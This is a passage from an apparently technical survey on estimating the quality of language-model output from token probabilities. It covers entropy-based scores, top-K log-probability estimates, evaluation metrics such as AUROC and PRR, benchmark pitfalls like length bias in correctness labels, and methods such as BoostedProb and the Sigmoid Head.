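Sequence entropy depends only on the prompt and the model, so all answers to one question share the same value. It can help decide which questions to pass to a person, but not which of several answers to keep. It also counts "Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that have the same meaning.

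### Other ways to summarise the distributions

Mean token entropy can be high for reasons unrelated to error. Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, tracked the running value of this mean through correct solutions to school mathematics problems. With Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on, the mean kept rising to the end, even though the right answer often appeared about a third of the way through. With thinking off, it rose briefly, then dropped and stayed flat.

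A common alternative is the maximum token entropy, the value at the most uncertain step. It can catch one doubtful name in an otherwise predictable sentence, but a longer output has more chances to contain a high value. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the maximum with the mean. They first collect token entropies from a set of earlier outputs, ideally correct ones. If $F_0(h)$ is the share of those entropies that are at most $h$, their Calibrated Entropy Score is

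$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{H}) \cdot F_0(H_{\max})}$$

Villani and colleagues score an output by comparing its mean and maximum token entropy with entropies collected from a set of outputs. A high score suggests an error. For example, an output whose mean exceeds 60% of the collected values and whose maximum exceeds 99% of them scores 0.77. They tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets. For the two models they present as representative, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the version that needs no correctness labels had average AUROCs of 0.665 and 0.678. Their length-normalised entropy baseline reached 0.660 and 0.674, so adding the maximum helped very little. They computed the scores on the same outputs from which they had collected the entropies, and they note that the method weakens on outputs of fewer than ten tokens.

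In the paper's results table, the perplexity row matches the length-normalised entropy row to three decimals on every dataset for both models. Such a match would be very unlikely unless one score were a direct transformation of the other, so the comparison probably can't show whether entropy works better than surprisal.

The variance of surprisal, also known as varentropy, measures how much surprisal differs among the tokens the model could write at one step:

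$$V_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\bigl(-\log_2 p_t(v) - H_t\bigr)^2$$

Varentropy, the variance of surprisal over the next-token distribution, is 0 for two tokens at 0.5 and about 8 bits² for one token at 0.5 and fifty others at 0.01. It is also 0 both when one token has all the probability and when fifty tokens share it equally, so it is hard to interpret without the entropy. It differs from the standard deviation $s$ in the previous section, which is computed across the chosen tokens in the text.

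Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far each distribution is from uniform. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, self-certainty is the average over the output of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} \log_2\bigl(V \cdot p_t(v)\bigr)$$

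Self-certainty is zero for a uniform distribution and grows as the distribution becomes more concentrated. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally, including the many thousands that the model would almost never write. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and two of them share nearly all the probability equally. If the other 998 share a total of 0.001, the entropy is 1.02 bits and the self-certainty is 9.9 bits. If they share only 0.000001, the entropy is 1.00 bits and the self-certainty is 19.9 bits. The self-certainty has doubled, although the two likely tokens are still equally probable.

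These very small probabilities may be related to correctness, though it is not obvious why. Kang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from Llama 3.1 8B on a set of competition mathematics problems and found that correct answers had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity did not clearly separate the two, and it favoured outputs that contained no answer. They developed self-certainty for choosing among sampled answers. It must be computed from the unfiltered distribution, because it becomes infinite when a sampler sets the probabilities of excluded tokens to zero.

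### Entropy from the top few log-probabilities

Many commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most probable tokens at each step, often up to 20. The simplest estimate of the entropy adds up the terms for these $K$ tokens and omits the rest:

$$\tilde{H}_K = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{(k)} \log_2 p_{(k)}$$

Here $p_{(k)}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most probable token. Every omitted term is positive or zero, so the estimate can only be too low. If one token has probability 0.5 and fifty have 0.01 each, the top 20 tokens add up to 0.69, leaving out 0.31. How much this matters depends on what one assumes about the missing probability.

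| Treatment of the missing 0.31 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 1.76 |
| Treat it as one extra token | 2.29 |
| Assume only that no hidden token is likelier than the 20th | at least 3.82 |
| Spread it evenly over the rest of a 199,997-token vocabulary | at most 7.7 |
| True value | 3.82 |

Toney-Wails and Wails added the extra token and acknowledged that the result is probably a slight underestimate. The third row gives a lower bound, which relies on the returned tokens being the most probable ones. Each hidden token has a probability of at most $p_{(K)}$ and so a surprisal of at least $-\log_2 p_{(K)}$. Together, the hidden tokens therefore add at least the missing probability times that surprisal to the entropy. The bound equals the true value here only because the hidden tokens are exactly as probable as the 20th token.

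At most steps, the distribution is far less spread out than this. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 3.1, the median probability outside the top 10 tokens was below 0.0001. But the median reveals little about the most uncertain steps, where the bias is largest and a detector most needs the entropy.

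Their entropy production rate (EPR) is the mean of $\tilde{H}_K$ over the output. They tested it on four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, using the top 15 log-probabilities. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and from 0.63 to 0.68 on WebQuestions. On both datasets it beat SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers, for three of the four models. Its AUROC was highest, at 0.73 to 0.91, for detecting answers that a model had written without the relevant page of a financial report, but this test had only 50 questions about a single report.

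Moslonka and colleagues also trained a weighted version on answers labelled as right or wrong. It learns a separate weight for each rank's entropy term and uses the largest term at each rank as well as the mean. This raised the AUROC on TriviaQA to between 0.82 and 0.86, and the version trained on TriviaQA reached 0.65 to 0.73 on WebQuestions. Performance levelled off at about 8 to 10 log-probabilities per token. The method can raise false alarms when the model is uncertain about wording, especially at the start of an answer. The comparison doesn't include a simple score such as mean surprisal, so it shows that truncated entropy is informative but not that it improves on the probability of the chosen tokens.

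Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, also use a "top K", but theirs consists of whole answers. They generate ten answers with a form of beam search that favours variety, and keep those whose sequence probability is above a threshold. Their score, PRO, applies the bound from the third row of the table to the sequence entropy. If $p_1 \geq \dots \geq p_K$ are the probabilities of the answers kept,

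$$\text{PRO} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i \;-\; \Bigl(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\Bigr)\log p_K$$

When only one answer is kept, the formula reduces to that answer's total surprisal. The term for the missing probability matters much more for answers than for tokens, because ten answers may cover only a small part of the distribution. Without the term, ten answers with probability 0.001 each would score 0.1 bits in total and two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.47 bits, so the model would look more certain in the first case, where it is far less certain. With the term, the scores are 10 bits and 0.47 bits. Nguyen and colleagues computed their sequence-entropy baseline without the term, which may be why the baseline did badly.

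PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739 over five models and three question-answering datasets, compared with 0.715 for the total surprisal of the most likely answer and 0.600 for the sequence-entropy baseline. About two thirds of PRO's gain over total surprisal came from Llama 2 13B on two of the datasets, where the AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.802 and from 0.600 to 0.716. The average gain across the other 13 combinations of model and dataset was 0.009. PRO also benefited from having its threshold tuned on about 100 labelled questions for each model and dataset, and the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90.

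The theory's bound also assumes that the answers are all different, but an example in the paper lists "John Quincy Adams" three times with probability 0.455 each, which adds up to more than one. The resulting score is 0.404 nats, whereas counting the name once gives 1.36. Repetition therefore lowers the uncertainty score, so PRO may work partly because it measures agreement among the answers.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

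Anyone who runs an open-weight model can obtain the full distribution. With hosted models, access depends on the provider and sometimes on the settings. According to Artefact, the company behind EPR, at the time of GPT-5.4 Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities, Google's returned them, and OpenAI's returned them for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini only with the reasoning effort set to "none". A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api* quotes the same condition for GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's migration guide. For these OpenAI models, the scores therefore apply to answers given without reasoning, which may differ from those a user would get with reasoning on.

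Even then, the alternatives may be missing. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 models returned the sampled token's log-probability but an empty list of alternatives. That is enough to compute surprisal and perplexity but not entropy. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, which also lists GPT-6 models, warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, so developers have to check the model they plan to use.

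Anyone calculating entropy from an interface's log-probabilities needs to know whether the interface computes them before or after applying the temperature. According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, typically compute them before, as if the temperature were 1. Bin and colleagues include the temperature in their definition of token entropy. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to a distribution of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers its entropy from 0.47 bits to about 0.10. To test an interface, one can send the same prompt at two temperatures and compare the log-probabilities for the first token. They should be nearly identical if the interface computes them before applying the temperature. Scores from such an interface remain comparable across temperature settings, but the temperature still affects which text the model writes. When Moslonka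 and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 for Falcon 3 10B, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01.

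## How quality scores are tested, and how a test can mislead

To test whether a score tracks quality, researchers compute it for outputs whose quality they have measured, either by human ratings or by automatic comparison with a reference. They then use a single statistic to summarize how well the score agrees with measured quality. The result depends on which statistic they choose and how they measured quality, and some errors in the quality measure make a score seem to track quality better than it does.

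### Correlation, AUROC and PRR

Suppose human raters have judged six translations on a scale from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Translation | Mean log-probability | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 80 |
| B | −0.2 | 40 |
| C | −0.3 | 90 |
| D | −0.4 | 70 |
| E | −0.5 | 60 |
| F | −0.6 | 20 |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the scores $c_i$ and the ratings $q_i$ comes to a straight line:

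$$r = \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})(q_i - \bar{q})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2 \, \sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.53 here. One extreme value can change it a lot. If translation F had a mean log-probability of −3.0, the correlation would rise to 0.75, although the order of the translations would be the same. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, so it is 0.54 in both cases. Vashurin and colleagues object that a correlation reveals little about how much quality a system would gain by acting on the score.

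AUROC requires every output to be either correct or incorrect, so with ratings someone has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50 points, there are four good translations and two bad ones, which makes eight good-bad pairs. The good translation has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.625. With a cut-off of 75 it is 0.875, and with a cut-off of 30 it is 1. Vashurin and colleagues call the cut-offs in published work "quite arbitrary" and conclude that the results of different papers are not comparable. Multiple-choice answers do not have this problem, since they are either right or wrong.

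The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) uses the ratings as they are. Evaluators discard outputs one at a time, starting with the lowest quality score, and track the average rating of the rest.

| Number discarded | Average rating, discarding by score | Best possible | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 68 | 68 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 60 |

Plotted against the share discarded, each column gives a curve, and PRR compares the areas under the curves:

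$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{best}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

We can approximate the areas by adding up the gains over random order. This gives 28 for the score and 43 for the best order, so the PRR is about 0.65. A score that discards the better outputs first has a negative PRR. If we kept discarding until only one translation was left, the PRR would fall to 0.49, because the bad translation B would remain until the last step. In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) stop at half, arguing that discarding more artificially inflates the quality figures. In any case, few users would accept a system that withheld most of its answers.

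PRR measures the share of the possible gain that a score achieves, so it doesn't show how large the gain is. If each of the six ratings were a tenth as far from their average, the PRR would still be 0.65, but discarding half the translations would raise the average by one point instead of ten.

### A good ranking is not a probability

Spearman's correlation, AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling or exponentiating every log-probability leaves all three unchanged, so they cannot show whether a score is accurate as the probability that an output is good. If translation A has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.1, its sequence probability is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. It would still rank first among translations of equal length, but anyone who read 0.018 as the chance that the translation is good would reject the translation.

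A score can also be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that a constant score equal to the share of correct answers has no calibration error. If a model is right 70% of the time, a score of 0.7 for every answer is accurate on average but useless for deciding which answers to check. Their survey covers 159 papers on uncertainty methods. Of the 146 that try to predict correctness, 81 report only ranking measures, so more than half don't show whether the scores match the actual rate of correct answers.

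### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues built LM-Polygraph so that researchers could compare methods on the same outputs with the same measures. It has seven datasets for whole outputs: questions about a passage in a conversation (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), two sets of translations into English, and one-sentence summaries (XSum). The token-probability tests used two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B.

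Accuracy is the quality measure for MMLU and GSM8K. Most of the other results rely on AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether two texts agree in content. For question answering, AlignScore checks whether the output supports the reference answer, so an added explanation does not lower the score. Translations are also scored with COMET, a neural translation metric, and summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order in the output and the reference.

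The table gives the PRR with up to half the outputs discarded, for Stable LM and then Mistral. The last column gives results for a method that samples several answers and uses a second model to estimate how strongly they imply one another.

| Task and quality measure | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, AlignScore | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.35 |
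| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.08 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.41 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
| French–English, COMET | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| French–English, AlignScore | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.22 |
| German–English, COMET | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.41 / 0.34 |
| German–English, AlignScore | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
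| XSum, ROUGE-L | −0.24 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| XSum, AlignScore | −0.09 / 0.06 | −0.41 / −0.33 | 0.30 / 0.30 |

Sequence probability does best where the answer is a single letter. Comparing samples provides little information there, since a model that picks from a few options gives few distinct answers. Comparing samples does somewhat better on the two free-form question sets, and neither approach is clearly better on mathematics.

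The translation rows are harder to interpret. Both rows for each language pair use the same translations, but the probability scores mostly do better when COMET is the quality metric, and sampling clearly does better when AlignScore is. Perhaps COMET and the translating model both give high scores to fluent, typical wording, which would help the probability scores, or perhaps AlignScore is insensitive to differences that matter to a translator. The benchmark alone cannot show which explanation, if either, is correct.

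For models that return only text, the benchmark compares sampling with stated confidence. With GPT-4o mini on MMLU, stated confidence scored at most 0.44 and sampling at most 0.32. On TriviaQA, stated confidence scored between 0.26 and 0.55, depending on the wording of the request, and sampling scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

The benchmark also tests single claims in biographies that models wrote in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. GPT-4 labelled each claim as supported or not. On a sample, it agreed with human labels for 98% of the English claims and 89% of the others. The AUROC of the claim's own probability ranged from 0.51 in Chinese to 0.65 in English. Claim-conditioned probability, which discounts alternatives that would leave the meaning unchanged, scored 0.61 to 0.74.

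### What happens on longer outputs

Vashurin and colleagues also pooled the outputs of all tasks and both models and sorted them by length into groups of about equal size. They measured quality with AlignScore.

| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
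| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The test result for sequence probability falls from 0.71 on short answers to 0.26 on long ones, and the result for mean token entropy falls from 0.68 to 0.17. Comparing samples gives nearly the same result on both. Vashurin and colleagues therefore recommend probability scores for short answers and comparing samples for long ones.

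That advice is sensible, but the table probably exaggerates how well every method works on long outputs. Agreement among samples has a PRR of 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters. Translations and summaries probably supply most outputs of that length, yet the method's PRR with AlignScore never exceeds 0.31 on any of those datasets separately. Mixing the tasks may explain the difference. The average AlignScore was between 0.81 and 0.85 for translations but only 0.03 and 0.07 for summaries, so a method can get a high PRR by assigning more uncertainty to summaries than to translations, even if it can't tell a good translation from a bad one. The decline with length also combines the effect of length with the change from letter answers on exams to summaries and worked solutions.

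The very low averages for summaries are a warning, because they leave little difference in quality for any score to detect. They come from comparing each summary with a reference. In the *CoCoA* tests, Vashurin and colleagues instead compared XSum summaries with the source article, and Mistral's average was 0.80. The PRR of its sequence probability rose from 0.06 to 0.29, and that of mean token entropy rose from −0.33 to 0.18, while that of agreement among samples fell from 0.30 to 0.14. The probability scores went from useless to better than agreement among samples. It seems this was mainly because the later test measured whether the article supports the summary, while the earlier one measured whether the summary matches one particular sentence.

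A test's result also depends on which output is scored. On question answering with greedy decoding, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.41 to 0.48 across the three models in the *CoCoA* tests, and perplexity had 0.38 to 0.46. When the tests scored the most probable of several sampled answers, perplexity did much better than sequence probability, with 0.53 to 0.63 compared with 0.34 to 0.44. The most probable sample was about as good as the greedy answer or better on three of the four question sets, but much worse on GSM8K. Llama's accuracy there was 55% with greedy decoding and 26% with the most probable sample, perhaps because the solution with the highest total probability tends to be short.

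### Whether probabilities add to sampled answers

Comparing rival methods does not show whether they carry the same information. Liang and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict whether an answer is correct. One classifier used features based on the meanings of 20 sampled answers and the greedy answer, and another also used token probabilities from the greedy answer. The study used two versions of Qwen2.5 7B and one of Llama 3.1 8B.

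On TriviaQA, adding the probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.013, from a baseline between 0.87 and 0.88. The gains on MMLU were at most 0.007. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the change ranged from −0.003 to 0.007. Someone who has already generated 20 samples and trained a classifier therefore gains little from token probabilities on such questions. The experiment only added the probabilities to the other features, so it does not show how well they would do alone, which matters to someone who can generate only one answer.

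### When the score and the correctness measure share a bias

AUROC depends on labels that mark each output as correct or incorrect, and in most tests an automatic correctness measure supplies them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what happens when some labels are wrong. Let $a$ be the share of outputs labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of outputs labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. Suppose also that the labelling errors have nothing to do with the score, once we know whether an output is truly correct. Their formula then simplifies to

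$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the better method still scores higher as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1. In a small sample, chance can still reverse the order of two methods with similar AUROCs. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that independent errors affect all methods equally when the sample is large enough.

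Errors in the correctness measure do more harm when they correlate with the score. Imagine 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong, with half of each group short and half long. A score that ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half. Suppose the correctness measure marks the 25 long right answers as wrong. The 25 answers marked right are then all short, while 50 of the 75 marked wrong are long. The measured AUROC is 0.83, although the score contains no information about correctness.

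Grading answers by word overlap can make sequence probability look like a better signal of quality than it is, because both penalise long answers. The usual version of ROUGE-L combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is "Edinburgh", the answer "Edinburgh" scores 1, but "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" scores only 0.29, below the common cut-off of 0.5. Sequence probability also falls with every added word. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have a similar effect, by both raising a model's uncertainty and reducing the overlap with the reference.

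They then looked for this effect in practice, using seven correctness measures, four question-answering datasets, four models of about 7 billion parameters, and eight uncertainty methods. The measures included word overlap, similarity between numerical representations of the texts, AlignScore, and a large language model that judged each answer against the reference. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, so their answers were often longer than the references. Four people also rated each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B.

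The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the correctness measure. When word overlap or text similarity was used, answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty methods. When AlignScore or the language model judge was used, answer length came last. These two measures also agreed best with the human ratings, which supports the view that length had done well because of labelling errors. Cut-offs added to the problem, since some common choices gave nearly every answer the same label and agreed with people no more often than chance.

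A variant of ROUGE-L that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer does not penalise long answers. But it gives full marks to "Edinburgh or Glasgow" when only one is correct, so a model could score well by listing several answers.

### Older results and model judges

Older comparisons based on word overlap need rechecking, especially where sequence probability beat scores that correct for length. According to Santilli and colleagues, the TokenSAR study by Duan and colleagues used ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5. Sequence probability's lead over the length-normalised score in that study may be partly due to a length bias it shares with ROUGE-L. Its good results shouldn't be dismissed altogether, though, because it also did well in LM-Polygraph on multiple-choice accuracy, and with AlignScore, which showed no dependence on length in the human-rated sample.

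Researchers can also favour a method, even unintentionally, through their choice of correctness measure. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed that choosing the measure to suit a particular method could improve its ranking on question answering. They also found that two families of word-overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE, disagreed substantially with each other and with model judges. A result that holds under several measures is more convincing than one that depends on a single measure. Answer length is also an easy baseline to add, and it helps expose the problem.

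Santilli and colleagues recommend using models as judges, but a judge can share a bias with a score too. The clearest danger is using the same model to judge answers and to compute their uncertainty, because its mistakes can then affect both results. Vocabulary or style may also influence both a judge and a model's stated confidence. In their own experiment, one of the eight methods was a small classifier trained on labels from Qwen2.5 72B, which later served as the judge, so the classifier could have learned some of the judge's errors.

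Such errors seem to have been fairly rare on short factual questions with a reference answer. The human ratings from this study provide little evidence that they are also rare in translation and summarisation, where people often disagree about what is correct. Santilli and colleagues advise checking a judge against human annotators before using it on a new task.

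## When several wordings are correct

The German sentence "Ich werde anfangen" translates equally well as "I will begin" or "I will start". *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) uses this pair to show why a good token can have a low probability. Suppose the training data contain both translations equally often. After "I will", every token except "begin" counts as wrong in one example, and every token except "start" counts as wrong in the other. A model that gives "begin" a probability of 0.99 and "start" 0.01 has a loss of 0.01 on the first example and 4.61 on the second, an average of 2.31. If it gives each verb 0.5, the loss is 0.69 on both examples, which is the lowest possible average.

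Good alternatives have to share a total probability of one, so a perfectly trained model would give each verb a probability of only 0.5. It would give a right answer the same probability if it could not decide between that answer and a wrong one. Dinh and Niehues call the low probability of good alternatives ambiguity-induced underconfidence. The model is underconfident only if we read the probability as a judgement of quality, since 0.5 is correct as a forecast of the next word.

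Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, saw this effect when they compared two tasks for Whisper, OpenAI's speech model. Transcribing a recording leaves almost no choice of words, and most of the tokens Whisper chose had probabilities close to 1. When it translated speech into English, the probabilities were much more spread out. Two annotators looked at samples from both tasks and usually found one valid next token in transcription and more than one in translation. In one translation from Vietnamese, most of the probability at one step was split between a comma, "like" and "such as", all of which were acceptable. In another example, a low probability did signal a mistake, when Whisper wrote "raccoons" instead of "giraffes".

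### Wording, content and ignorance

A model writing a biography can be uncertain at the same time about what to say next, how to word it, and the fact itself. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these three kinds of uncertainty. Only uncertainty about the fact is a reason to suspect an error. Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and gives the next word these probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

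| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.5 |
| physics | 0.25 |
| mathematics | 0.125 |
| maths | 0.125 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits. If each word belongs to one topic and has one meaning, the chain rule for entropy splits this total exactly:

$$H(\text{word}) = H(\text{topic}) + H(\text{meaning} \mid \text{topic}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The choice between giving a year and giving a subject contributes 1 bit. The choice between physics and mathematics contributes 0.5 bits, because it is an even choice that arises half the time. The choice between "mathematics" and "maths" contributes the remaining 0.25 bits. Less than a third of the entropy therefore comes from uncertainty about the fact. If the four words were "physics", "chemistry", "law" and "medicine", with the same probabilities, the entropy would still be 1.75 bits, but all of it would come from uncertainty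 about the fact. Token entropy adds the three kinds of uncertainty together, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. Surprisal has the same problem, since "maths" has a surprisal of 3 bits even though the model gives probability to only two subjects.

Many papers divide uncertainty more coarsely into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge or ability, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task or the input, so further training would not remove it. Uncertainty about wording is aleatoric. Uncertainty about the subject of the woman's degree seems epistemic, but it would be partly aleatoric if she had graduated in both physics and mathematics.

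### Competition between wordings in multiple choice

When probability is split between wordings of the same answer, this can change which answer a model appears to choose. One way to give a model a multiple-choice test is to compute the probability of each option after the question and take the most probable one as its answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a correct option can lose probability to other wordings that are not on the list. If the option is "computer", any probability the model gives to "PC" does not count towards it.

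*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) illustrates this with a question whose correct option is "whirlpool bath" and whose wrong option is "puddle". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.05, "puddle" has 0.08, and "hot tub", which is not an option, has 0.20. The test records "puddle" as the model's answer, although the two names for the bath have 0.25 between them. The paper measures the competition as the probability lost to synonyms, added up over the options $\mathcal{L}$:

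$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \bigl(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $G_\ell$ is the set of all wordings of option $\ell$, including the listed one. The result in the example is 0.20 if "puddle" has no synonyms.

Since nobody can list every synonym, Holtzman and colleagues compare each option's probability with its usual probability in that kind of task. Suppose the question raises the probability of "puddle" from 0.04 to 0.08 and that of "whirlpool bath" from 0.005 to 0.05. The correct option, "whirlpool bath", wins because it became ten times as likely, while "puddle" became only twice as likely. This works best when "hot tub" takes about the same share of the probability with and without the question, because that share then cancels out.

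Competition between wordings cannot change the answer if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. With 0.60 on "whirlpool bath", 0.25 on "puddle" and 0.15 on everything else, "puddle" would reach only 0.40 even if all the rest were other wordings of it. Asking the model for an option's letter largely avoids the problem, which may be one reason sequence probability did so well on letter answers in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

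### BoostedProb: adding up the likely tokens

In free text there is no list of options, but good alternatives often stand out from the rest of the distribution. BoostedProb, the remedy that Dinh and Niehues proposed in 2025, adds up their probabilities. It first sorts the tokens from most to least probable and looks for large drops. With the settings that Dinh and Niehues chose, the drop after the token at rank $i$ is significant if

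$$p_{(i)} - p_{(i+1)} > \max\bigl(0.3\,p_{(i)},\; 0.005\bigr)$$

Every token above the last significant drop in probability is dominant. If the model wrote a dominant token, that token's score is the total probability of all the dominant tokens. Any other token is scored by its own probability. The output's score is the average of its token scores.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and the rest fall gently from 0.02.

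| Rank | Probability | Drop to the next token | Drop needed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.120 | no |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.090 | yes |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.060 | yes |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.006 | no |

The last significant drop in probability comes after the third token, so the first three are dominant. Each of them scores 0.90, including the third, which has a probability of 0.20. The fourth token's score is just its probability, 0.02. The rule depends on the tail being smooth. If the fifth token had a probability of 0.010 instead of 0.018, the drop before it would count as significant, and the unlikely fourth token would score 0.92.

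Dinh and Niehues tested BoostedProb on 16 combinations of task, model and test set, covering translation of speech and text, summarisation and school mathematics. The average Pearson correlation with measured quality was 0.092 for raw probability, 0.221 for entropy and 0.286 for BoostedProb. On the ten translation sets, BoostedProb's correlation ranged from 0.240 to 0.688.

Part of BoostedProb's gain over raw probability may come from averaging. On one English–German set, raw probability has a correlation of 0.165 in both the 2025 paper and the 2026 paper, which multiplies token scores together. If the 2025 baseline was also a product, BoostedProb may have benefited from being a mean. But most of the gain on that set remains when both scores are products, with BoostedProb at 0.291 instead of 0.319. The gain was smaller in a test on single words that people had marked as good or bad, which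 doesn't require combining tokens. When the original translation models did the scoring, the Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect labels) rose from 0.159 for raw probability to 0.189 for BoostedProb. Entropy scored −0.108, probably because it ignores which word the model wrote.

Results outside translation were poor. Raw probability had almost no correlation with quality on summaries or mathematics. BoostedProb's correlation with quality was about 0.21 on summaries from two smaller models and 0.11 on mathematics from one of them, but below 0.01 in the other three cases. These results are partly due to the quality measure, BARTScore, which is the probability that another language model assigns to a text and is poorly suited to marking mathematics. For the mathematics answers of Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation with BoostedProb was 0.006 under BARTScore, 0.227 under ROUGE-L and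 −0.257 under BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the texts.

More fundamentally, BoostedProb also raises the score of a wrong token if that token is dominant. Whisper Tiny, a very small model, translated a Chinese sentence about trains, cars and other transport as "There we have it." After "There we", the dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", which are natural English continuations but unrelated to the source. BoostedProb did worse than raw probability for very weak models, and Dinh and Niehues advise scoring the output of such models with a stronger model.

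Stronger models can have the same problem. If a model assigns 0.50 to "Edinburgh" and 0.45 to "Glasgow", BoostedProb gives either city 0.95. The method assumes that all dominant tokens, those whose probabilities stand out, are acceptable. The annotators judged 89% of the dominant tokens valid in translation, but only 67% in transcription. The assumption is reasonable for translation but risky for a factual question with one right answer.

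### The Sigmoid Head: scoring each token separately

The final layer of a language model turns an internal vector into logits, which the softmax then forces to compete for probability. The Sigmoid Head that Dinh and Niehues introduced in 2026 is a second final layer. It reads the same vector, computes its own logits, and converts each one separately:

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_v}}$$

A logit of 3 gives a score of 0.95 whatever the other logits are, so "begin" and "start" can both score 0.95. The model still uses the original layer to generate text, and that layer's weights do not change.

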